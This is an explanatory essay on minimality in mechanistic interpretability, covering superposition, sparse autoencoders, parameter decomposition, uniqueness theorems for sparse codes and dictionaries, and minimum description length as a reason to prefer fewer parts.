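# Minimality in mechanistic decomposition: explaining a neural network with as few parts as possible

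## What a decomposition is and which parts are counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually start with a *decomposition*, which is a way of writing a network's weights, internal signals or computation as a collection of parts that people can study one at a time. Every network has infinitely many decompositions, just as 7 can be written as 3 + 4 or 10 − 3. Many of them reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. A popular rule is minimality, which means choosing the decomposition that needs the fewest parts. Which decomposition that is depends on what is counted, and this differs between methods.

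A neural network turns an input, such as a text or a picture, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the list by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each entry, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix entries are the network's *weights*, or *parameters*, which stay fixed after training. The numbers passed between layers are the *activations*, which vary with the input. One entry of such a list, after ReLU or a similar function, is a *neuron*. Most language models today use the transformer architecture, which alternates two kinds of layer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work as just described, separately at each position in the text. Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several *attention heads* that do this in parallel.

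### Why neurons and heads make poor parts

The obvious parts are the ones the engineers built in, such as neurons, attention heads and layers. In an ideal image classifier, one neuron would respond to the colour red and another to dog snouts, so each neuron could count as a part. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that some neurons do behave this way, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which inspected every attention head in the small language model GPT-2 Small, reports the same problem in heads. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge whole layers too coarse.

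A single function is also often spread across many units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model and found that several attention heads jointly carry out even a task as basic as looking back at the previous word.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. A feature here is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "this text is in French". Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions, and they varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, one per dimension, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as arrows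 pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If the arrows have length 1, switching on one feature at full strength produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a negative offset can remove the positive ones, if few features are active at once. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

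Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are no more features than neurons, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

### Taking apart activations, circuits and weights

Most of the search for better units has gone into activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that takes the activations *h* at one point of the large network and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns *h* into a longer list *z*, and a decoder *D* turns *z* back into an approximation of *h*. Each entry of *z*, together with its direction in the decoder, is a *latent*. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

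$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of non-zero entries, written L0, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, has no slope to follow. Penalising the sizes instead also shrinks latents that should be active. One family of variants therefore drops the penalty, keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues. Theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary gives such a sparse description, but real activations may not meet those conditions.

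A *transcoder* has the same shape and penalty, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore describe what the layer does, not just the activations at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

Circuit discovery starts from a given set of parts and looks for the few that matter. It treats the network as a graph. The nodes may be heads, MLP layers or SAE latents, and the edges are the routes by which information passes between them. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers consider responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one head copies each symbol's identity to the next position, so the position holding C also contains the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this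 information to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work of Bushnaq and colleagues, illustrates the aim in its plain-language *Paper Summary*. A model's weights might encode that Paris is the capital of France, and on a prompt that does not need this fact, one should be able to remove it from the weights without hurting the answer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method. It combines all the network's weights into one long vector θ and looks for vectors P₁, P₂, … of the same length, called *components*, that add up to θ, with only a few needed for any one input.

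Full-length vectors are expensive to store, so later versions work with *subcomponents*, each confined to a single weight matrix W and to rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction, *v*, and writes along one direction, *u*. The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. The method may use more rank-one matrices than the matrix being decomposed has rows or columns, which allows it to represent mechanisms in superposition.

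### Ablation and three kinds of faithfulness

Researchers test whether a part matters on a given input by removing it, which is called *ablation*, and observing how the output changes. They can remove a part by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on a different input. For weights, they multiply each subcomponent by a mask m between 0 and 1, which also allows partial removal. Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict a *causal importance* g, from 0 to 1, for every subcomponent at every position in the text. The mask may then take any value from g to 1, so a subcomponent with importance 0 can be removed wholly, partly or not at all, while one with importance 1 must stay intact.

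Researchers also use ablation to judge whether a decomposition fits the network, and they use "faithful" for three separate requirements. *Behavioural faithfulness* means that the chosen parts give the same outputs as the whole network. This is the usual standard for circuits, but circuits often don't meet it. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

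*Parameter faithfulness* means that the components add up to the network's actual weights, so their full sum necessarily behaves like the network. Braun and colleagues note that the converse fails, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In a simple example from Elhage and colleagues, a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at the input) are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow are multiplied by M⁻¹. The numbers inside the model change, but every output stays the same.

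*Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the parts compute the output in the way the network does. This can't be observed directly, so the working test is whether the output stays the same when any combination of the supposedly unused parts is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose component A adds 3 to some output and component B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would count both as unused. Removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so the stricter test counts both as used. Thirty supposedly unused parts have about a billion combinations, so methods have to test only a sample.

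### What "fewest" can mean

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were in use, and on average 205 of those, about 2%, were active at any one position in a text. Any of these three subcomponent counts could fairly be called the model's number of parts.

Parameter decomposition tries to reduce the number of parts active on a single input. This is *per-input minimality*, and an SAE's sparsity penalty serves the same purpose. The size of the whole dictionary is a separate quantity, which the user of an SAE normally fixes in advance. Circuit discovery counts nodes or edges, usually for one task at a time, and "minimal" can mean two things there. If a behaviour can run through head 1 alone or through heads 2 and 3 together, the pair is *subset-minimal*, because removing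 either head breaks it, but it is not the *smallest* circuit. A decomposition can also be judged by the size of each part, in rank or number of weights, which Braun and colleagues treat as a separate criterion called *simplicity*.

These counts can disagree even for very small objects. For example, the matrix that stores five features in two neurons has two rows and five columns. If the pentagon of feature arrows is turned so that no arrow lies along an axis, all ten weights are nonzero. We can split the matrix by neuron into its two rows or by feature into its five columns, and either way the parts add up exactly to the matrix. When only the third feature is present, the split by feature needs only the third column, while the split by neuron needs both rows.

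| Split | Parts in total | Active, one feature present | Active, three features present | Rank of each part | Weights in each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| By feature | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsplit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The split by neuron has 2 parts in total, and the split by feature has 5. On an input with one feature, however, the split by feature has 1 active part and the split by neuron has 2. If three features tend to occur together, the split by neuron again has fewer active parts, 2 rather than 3. The preference for the split by feature therefore depends as much on the data, in which few features are present at once, as on the weights.

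The count also depends partly on convention. Two rank-one pieces that always switch on together can be counted as two parts or merged into one part of rank two. Convention affects comparisons between methods too, because a cross-layer transcoder latent writes to several layers while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared their method with transcoders under three counts: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. Their method did better on all three, but the advantage disappeared once they matched the training objectives.

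### Two trivial answers

The unsplit matrix in the table has the fewest parts in total and never uses more than one. Likewise, treating an entire network as a single part is faithful in all three senses but explains nothing. Only the size of the part counts against this decomposition, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues insist on simple parts. In the scheme of Braun and colleagues, setting the weight on rank to zero merges all the components into one, and the method returns the original network.

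The other extreme is a decomposition with one part for every input. For each training example, one can invent a component that produces the right output on that example by itself, then add one leftover component so that the sum equals the real weights. Every input again needs only a single part, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this construction and remark that one could invent the components for individual examples without looking inside the network. Sharkey and colleagues warn that making sparse dictionaries ever larger and sparser also ends with one latent per data point. Parameter decomposition rules out the lookup table by requiring that unused parts be removable in any combination.

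A low count is therefore not enough, and the methods all add further conditions. Researchers disagree about how much meeting those conditions establishes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as simple components that add up to the weights, with only a few used on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues call such components strong candidates, provided one first accepts that real networks have mechanisms in this sense. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a single true decomposition, and would judge each one by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Useful decompositions lie somewhere between one part for the whole network and one part for each input, but it remains an open question whether the one with the fewest parts shows how the network works.

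## When sparsity picks out a single factorisation

Suppose a weight matrix W is the product of two matrices, W = AB. Each column of A, multiplied by the matching row of B, is one part, and the parts add up to W. But for every invertible matrix R it is also true that

$$W = (AR)(R^{-1}B),$$

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. The columns of AR and the rows of R⁻¹B form different parts, equally many, with the same sum. The same holds for activations. If the columns of a matrix X are a network's activations on many inputs, and X = DZ for a dictionary D and codes Z, then DR and R⁻¹Z fit just as well. So a perfect fit can't settle which parts are the right ones. Sparsity sometimes can, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it leaves only one answer. An explanation is then *identifiable*.

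### Rotations and simple structure

Psychologists encountered this ambiguity in the first half of the twentieth century. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few underlying factors, and rotating the factors doesn't change the fit. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an exam whose results reduce to two dimensions, which an analyst might read as linguistic and mathematical ability. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the same results reduce equally well to overall ability and a leaning towards one subject or the other. Charles Spearman and many others objected that factors can't mean anything if they can be rotated so freely.

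Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation by *simple structure*. He wanted the one with "the smallest number of non-vanishing entries in each row" of the factor matrix. In the exam example, a student with linguistic ability 1 and mathematical ability 0 has one non-zero entry on the original axes, but two entries of about 0.71 on the rotated ones. If there are many such specialists, simple structure favours the original axes. Thurstone checked his solutions by plotting the factors in pairs and looking for points that formed two streaks along the axes. He warned that if the points were spread evenly inside a circle, no choice of axes would be convincing. He could not prove that a simple structure was unique, but he offered five criteria that he thought were probably sufficient.

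Rohe and Zeng argue that he was largely right. The classical objection rests on a 1956 proof that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. But James Clerk Maxwell showed that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. With other distributions, the data contain information about the right axes. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has heavier tails than a Gaussian. If the factors are also independent of each other, Varimax, a standard rotation method from 1958, can find them. When Rohe and Zeng applied it to the words in 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the streaks lined up with the axes.

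### Why SVD and non-negative factorisation stop at the dimension

Factor analysis looks for fewer factors than there are measurements, whereas a network in superposition has more features than dimensions. This also rules out the best-known way of removing the ambiguity, singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular to each other, the vectors vᵢ are too, and the positive numbers σᵢ, the singular values, give the sizes of the parts. If the singular values all differ, the only freedom left is to flip the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together. The number of parts equals the rank of W, so by total count SVD is already minimal.

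SVD gives as many parts as the matrix's rank, which can't exceed its number of rows. The matrix from the previous section that stores five features in two neurons has two rows, so SVD returns at most two parts, and neither can be one of the five features arranged as a pentagon. SVD isn't even unique here. With arrows of length 1, both singular values equal √2.5 ≈ 1.58, so any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane gives a valid SVD.

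Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) has a similar limit. It requires every entry of A and B to be zero or positive, so parts can add but never cancel. This excludes most choices of R, but not all. If two parts have only positive entries, we can add a small multiple of A's first column to its second and subtract the same multiple of B's second row from its first. The product stays the same, and if the multiple is small enough, no entry becomes negative. This fails if the first row of B has a zero where the second has none, so here too uniqueness depends on zeros in the right places. A non-negative matrix with *n* rows also never needs more than *n* non-negative parts, since each row can be a part by itself. A search for the fewest parts therefore never finds more than the dimension, as with SVD. Most weight matrices also contain negative numbers, which a product of non-negative matrices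 cannot reproduce.

### The spark theorem

Representing more features than dimensions takes an *overcomplete* dictionary, one with more directions, or *atoms*, than dimensions. Even if D is known, each data point x then has infinitely many codes, because the system Dz = x has more unknowns than equations. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review what is known about the sparsest of them. The key quantity is the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with no weight equal to zero, cancels out. Donoho and Elad's theorem of 2003 then says:

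$$\text{if } Dz = x \text{ and } \|z\|_0 < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{spark}(D), \text{ then } z \text{ is the unique sparsest code for } x.$$

The proof is short. Let z′ be any other code for x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the non-zero entries of z − z′ pick out atoms that are linearly dependent, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. An entry of z − z′ can only be non-zero where z or z′ is, hence

$$\|z\|_0 + \|z'\|_0 \ge \|z - z'\|_0 \ge \mathrm{spark}(D).$$

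If z accounts for less than half of this total, z′ has to account for more than half.

In *n* dimensions any *n* + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most *n* + 1. Dictionaries with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, a common size for the activations of small language models, the theorem could cover codes with up to 384 active atoms, far more than SAEs use. The pentagon's spark is 3, so the theorem covers only one active feature at a time. When two features are active, any two of the five arrows span the plane, so all ten pairs give two-atom codes that are equally sparse.

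Computing the spark of a large dictionary is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. A much weaker guarantee, which is easier to check, uses the *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. If a code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries, it is the unique sparsest code. The coherence of *m* atoms in *n* dimensions can't be lower than √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))), which is about 0.033 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of this size with 40 active latents.

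### A case where the sparsest code is wrong

With the atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the data point (1, 1) can be written as a₁ + a₂, which uses two atoms, or as √2·a₃, which uses one. No two of the atoms are parallel, but all three are linearly dependent because a₁ + a₂ − √2·a₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. The one-atom code uses fewer atoms than half the spark, which is 1.5, so it is the unique sparsest code.

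Now suppose that a₁ means "red" and a₂ means "square", and that the network produced the point by adding them. The sparsest code is then not the one the network used. The theorem still holds, because it only identifies the sparsest code, not how the point arose. To conclude anything about the source, one must assume that the code which produced the point had fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries, and here it had two, which is too many.

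When a method learns the dictionary, sparsity itself favours adding a₃, even if the network uses only a₁ and a₂. Suppose 40% of inputs are red only, 40% are square only, and 20% are both, with equal strengths. A dictionary of a₁ and a₂ needs 1.2 active atoms per input on average, while one that also contains a₃ needs only 1. Limiting the dictionary's size would remove this advantage only if the limit happened to match the number of real features.

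### Uniqueness when the dictionary is unknown

An SAE has to learn its dictionary as well as the codes, so the spark theorem alone doesn't guarantee a unique factorisation. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the dictionary can be unique too. Suppose a dictionary D reconstructs every data point exactly, using *k* atoms for each, where *k* is less than spark(D)/2, and the data are diverse enough. Then any other dictionary that also does this is D with its atoms reordered and rescaled. Neither change matters for interpretation, since doubling an atom's length and halving its entry in the code doesn't change their product.

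The geometry is easiest to see for *k* = 2. All points built from atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and all points built from atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of atom 1. An alternative dictionary has only finitely many pairs of atoms, so if a plane contains enough points, several of them must use the same pair, and that pair spans the plane. The alternative dictionary therefore has the same planes, which meet in the same lines.

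Aharon and colleagues had to assume that the rival dictionary was well behaved too, in that it also met the spark condition and its codes met the same diversity conditions as the originals. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, dropped these assumptions. The rival may now be any dictionary with the same number of atoms that codes each point with at most *k* of them. For *m* atoms, Hillar and Sommer construct sets of

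$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

codes that guarantee uniqueness for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition. If the codes are random and the dictionary is fixed in advance, (k + 1) codes for each possible combination of *k* atoms suffice with probability 1. With 10 atoms and *k* = 2, that comes to 4,050 constructed samples or 135 random ones.

These numbers grow very fast. With 4,096 atoms and *k* = 40, even the random version requires about 10⁹⁸ samples, whereas Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activations. The proof shows that this many samples are enough, but fewer might also be enough, so the gap alone is no reason to expect failure. The more serious problem is that the proof assumes every combination of features occurs, and most combinations never occur in ordinary text.

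### Finding the sparsest code

Even when the sparsest code is unique, it may be infeasible to find. The obvious method is to try every set of *k* atoms, but for the SAE above there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. The problem is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect any efficient algorithm to solve all cases. Gradient descent doesn't work on L0 either, because L0 changes in jumps.

The usual substitute is the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which SAE training also penalises. It is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and standard software can find it. The example with three atoms shows why L1 produces zeros. Every code for the point (1, 1) has the form (1 − s, 1 − s, √2·s) for some number s. The L1 norm falls steadily from 2 at s = 0 to 1.41 at s = 1, where only a₃ is left. Minimising the sum of *squares* instead gives s = ½ and the code (0.5, 0.5, 0.71),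 which uses all three atoms.

Bruckstein and colleagues prove that minimising the L1 norm finds the sparsest code whenever that code has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) entries. Beyond that limit, minimising L1 and minimising L0 can give different codes. Suppose a point in three dimensions is the sum of two perpendicular atoms of length 1. This code has an L1 norm of 2. Suppose the dictionary also contains three atoms of length 1 clustered closely around the point's direction, and all three are needed to reach the point exactly. Their code has an L1 norm barely above √2 ≈ 1.41, so minimising L1 selects it over the sparser two-atom code.

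Orthogonal matching pursuit uses greedy search instead. It picks the atom that explains most of the data point, subtracts what that atom explains, and repeats this on the remainder, refitting all the chosen entries after each step. The same coherence condition guarantees its success, and in practice both methods do much better than their guarantees. Bruckstein and colleagues tested them on a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the guarantees covered only codes with a single entry, but both methods recovered the sparsest code when it had up to 26 entries.

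An SAE does neither of these things when it codes an input. Its encoder computes one weighted sum of the activations for each latent, then applies ReLU or keeps the largest *k*. It cannot adjust a latent's sum for what other latents already explain. A ReLU encoder fails on the three atoms above even when every input is a positive multiple of one atom. The latent for a₃ must stay off at (c, 0) and (0, c) for every c > 0, so neither its two input weights nor its offset can be positive. It therefore also stays off at (c, c), where it should be on. An encoder that keeps only the largest reading gets this case right, since the atom pointing in the same direction as the input always gives the largest reading. That argument no longer holds when several atoms are active and their readings mix.

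Nelson and colleagues generated 768-dimensional data from 4,096 random atoms, trained SAEs from different random starting points, and compared the codes after matching up the latents. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. With an SAE that permits negative entries, the encoder's codes had an overlap of 0.487. Matching pursuit raised this to 0.914 using the same learned dictionaries, so the dictionaries were nearly right and the low overlap came mainly from the encoder. An encoder with five rounds, each taking the previous round's code into account, reached 0.997 after training with an additional penalty on overlapping atoms.

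On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, by contrast, the five-round encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap fell from 0.526 to 0.375. Matching pursuit also gave less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in poor solutions. Another possibility is that these activations, unlike the synthetic data, don't come from 4,096 sparse atoms, in which case a better search for the sparsest code would have no single solution to converge on.

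### Theorems for sparse autoencoders

Recent work tries to replace the classical conditions with ones closer to those in which SAEs are used. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for the *minimal* set of features, which holds even if the number of features is unknown and larger than the number of dimensions. It still assumes a cap on the number of features in each data point, and notes that isolating the features may be impossible without its conditions.

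*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features because some come out too weak and others vanish. It proves full recovery in the limit where features are so rare that nearly every input with any feature has exactly one. The theorem also requires that features never interfere positively, meaning that no two of their directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon violate this. At most 2*n* directions in *n* dimensions can satisfy the requirement, or 1,536 for activations of length 768. Many SAEs have far larger dictionaries, so the theorem can't explain why they would work.

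Nelson and colleagues weaken a different condition. They first show that the codes may differ even if every training run finds the same dictionary. They prove this with a dictionary of four atoms in one plane. Any two of the atoms span the plane, so one encoder can describe its points with atoms 1 and 2 and another with atoms 3 and 4, at the same sparsity and with the same error. The construction is artificial, because all the atoms lie in a space of only *k* dimensions, but it shows that comparing dictionaries isn't enough.

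Their positive theorem excludes such cases by requiring that

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for some small δ, which means that the atoms involved are close to perpendicular. The classical version of this condition, the restricted isometry property, applies to every possible combination of *k* atoms, which nobody can check. Nelson and colleagues demand it only for atoms that appear in two codes the SAE actually produces. As in the proof of the spark theorem, the difference between two codes uses only atoms from one or the other, so this is enough to keep different codes from giving the same reconstruction. If the reconstruction error is also low and the codes are varied enough, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. When the researchers formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, they discovered that their original assumption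 about variety was too weak, and they replaced it with a stronger one.

This theorem is about whether SAEs agree with each other. Nelson and colleagues say that meeting its condition doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the features that generated the data. They call agreement a "bare minimum", since two runs that find different mechanisms can't both be right. SAEs trained from different random seeds often don't agree.

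### Do networks meet the assumptions?

Features in text are often correlated. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires that, for every latent, two independent inputs sometimes share that latent and no other. Two features that always occur together fail this test. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, only their sum is visible in the data, and the sparsest dictionary contains one atom for the pair. If their strengths vary independently, the data fill a plane, and any two directions in that plane can serve as the two atoms, which is the rotation problem in two dimensions.

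Hierarchical features fail the same test, because every input about dogs is also about animals, so two such inputs never share only "dog". If the two features keep a fixed ratio whenever both are present, the sparsest dictionary has one atom for "animal but not dog" and another for "dog, and therefore animal", so an input about dogs needs one atom instead of two. Researchers have observed a similar effect, called absorption, in trained SAEs.

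Dense features, which are active on most inputs, cause problems even when there are few of them. If one latent is active on every input, any two inputs share it, so no other latent can be the only one they have in common, and the theorem doesn't apply to the dictionary. An always-active feature with constant strength would be harmless because the SAE's learned offset can absorb it, but one with varying strength would not be. A feature that is active on 90% of inputs technically passes the test, but it is far from the extreme sparsity that *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* relies on.

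Noise matters because the exact theorems assume perfect reconstruction. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that sparse codes are in general unstable under noise, but prove that they are stable if they are sparse enough and the atoms are sufficiently different. If the true code z₀ has *k* entries and fits the data to within an error of δ, then the sparsest code ẑ that fits equally well satisfies

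$$\|\hat z - z_0\|^2 \le \frac{4\delta^2}{1-\mu(2k-1)}.$$

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extend such guarantees to learned dictionaries in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. They show that some atoms can be recovered even if the spark condition fails or the dictionary is larger than necessary.

For language models, however, the errors are large. The standard SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.41. Even with only ten active atoms and the lowest coherence possible at this size, the bound would allow an error of about 1.3 in the code, more than the length of the activation. With 40 active atoms, the bound's denominator is negative, so there is no bound. These are worst-case results, so the codes may be much more accurate than this, but the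 theorems don't show that they are.

These results all assume a sparse source, or at least sparse codes that fit the data well, and conclude that the factorisation is unique or nearly so. None of them shows that a network's activations have such a source. The sparsity of an SAE's output can't show it either, because an encoder that keeps the 40 largest readings returns at most 40 active latents for any input, including pure noise. Nelson and colleagues picture activations as lying on a curved surface, which the SAE covers with flat patches. If so, two SAEs could agree on every patch even though the network never uses the patches as separate units. Low reconstruction error at high sparsity, or streaks like Thurstone's in the data, would be some evidence of a sparse source, but only interventions on the network can test whether it computes with that source's atoms.

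## Description length as the reason to prefer fewer parts

Even if a network's sparsest factorisation is unique and can be found, that alone is no reason to think it describes the network better than other factorisations. The usual reason to prefer it comes from the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. According to this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them in bits. Since each part adds bits to the description, researchers can also trade the number of parts against their size.

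### Two-part codes

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob some data D. She first sends a model M and then whatever Bob still needs to recover the data. The total length is

$$L(D) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

Suppose the data are 1,000 coin tosses, 900 of them heads. Sending them one by one takes 1,000 bits. Alice can instead send the number of heads, which takes 10 bits, and then send the tosses in a code suited to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. An efficient code gives an outcome with probability P a length of −log₂ P bits, so each head takes 0.15 bits and each tail 3.32. The tosses then take 469 bits, for a total of 479. A "model" that lists every toss would leave nothing to send in the second part, but the model itself would take 1,000 bits.

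The link between length and probability also holds for the first part. Giving a model a 10-bit description is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, and the model with the shortest total description is the most probable one given that prior and the data. So MDL still needs assumptions about which models are likely, and choosing a code means making those assumptions.

### Why the sparsest autoencoder is not the shortest

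An early application to interpretability, by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treats a sparse autoencoder as a two-part code. Alice sends the dictionary once, and then, for every input, the active latents and their values. Naming one of D latents takes log₂ D bits. If L₀ latents are active and each value takes B bits, the cost per input is at most about

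$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A sparser SAE has fewer active latents to list per input, but it usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, so each latent's index takes more bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated description lengths for GPT-2 Small. A published SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, at 7 bits per value, needs 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 activations directly needs 5,376. At the sparse extreme, the dictionary has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and only one is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure multiplies the bits for the latent's value by the bits for its index instead of adding them. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE's code is still shorter, but by less, and partly because it loses information. It explains 93% of the variance,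 while the other two codes are exact. The stronger argument against the extreme dictionary is its size. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the length of the dictionary because Alice sends it only once, but a dictionary with an entry for every text would be far longer than any dataset.

They also trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had latents for small spots. The SAE that gave the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

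Sparsity and description length can also disagree about a single latent. In the previous section's example, 40% of inputs were red only, 40% square only and 20% both, and the network represented "both" by adding "red" and "square". A third latent for "red and square" lowered the average number of active latents from 1.2 to 1. Now count bits instead. A latent that is on with probability p costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

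bits per input. Two latents, each on 60% of the time, cost 1.94 bits. Three latents, on 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, cost 2.66. Description length therefore favours the two latents that the network uses, while L0 favours three.

This result depends on sending each latent separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require so that people can understand each latent without checking the others. If Alice could use one code for all the latents together, both dictionaries would need 1.52 bits, because they contain the same information. The result also depends on how often the features coincide. If each is present on 10% of inputs and both on 9%, two latents need 0.94 bits and three need 0.60, so the extra latent also gives the shorter description, whatever the network does.

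Minimising description length and minimising L0 can also favour different codes when features form a hierarchy. Suppose 20% of inputs are about animals and half of those are about birds. A standard SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal but not bird", which never occur together, and sending both takes 0.94 bits per input. Alice could instead send whether "animal" is on and, only if it is, whether "bird" is on, which takes 0.92 bits. A method that minimises L0 would not choose this shorter code, because it raises the average number of active latents from 0.2 to 0.3.

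### The price of a component

Braun and colleagues applied the same reasoning to weights. Here Alice sends *attributions*, numbers that measure how much each component influences the output on a given input. Suppose there are C components, all of rank one, and each attribution takes α bits. Sending all of them takes Cα bits. If most are zero, Alice can use fewer bits by sending only the nonzero ones, each with log₂ C bits for its index and α bits for its value. With C = 1,024 and α = 10, sending every attribution takes 10,240 bits, while sending only the nonzero ones takes 100 bits for an input with five active components.

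Some mechanisms may need more than rank one. Networks can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, and a circle takes two dimensions. Braun and colleagues treat a component of rank two as two rank-one pieces that share an index. If the pieces always act together, they cost 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components but only log₂ C + 2α as one. In general, the cost for an input x is

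$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\right) = \log_2 C \cdot N(x) + \alpha \cdot R(x),$$

where r_c is the rank of component c, summed over all the weight matrices it touches, N(x) is the number of active components and R(x) is their total rank. The first term is minimality and the second is simplicity, so a single cost yields both criteria. In training, Braun and colleagues replace both terms with smooth approximations.

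If α is zero, only the number of active components affects the description length, so all components merge into the original network. If α is very large, only the total rank matters. A merged component adds its full rank even when the input needs only part of it, so merging shortens the description only for pieces that almost always act together. In the limit of large α, all components have rank one.

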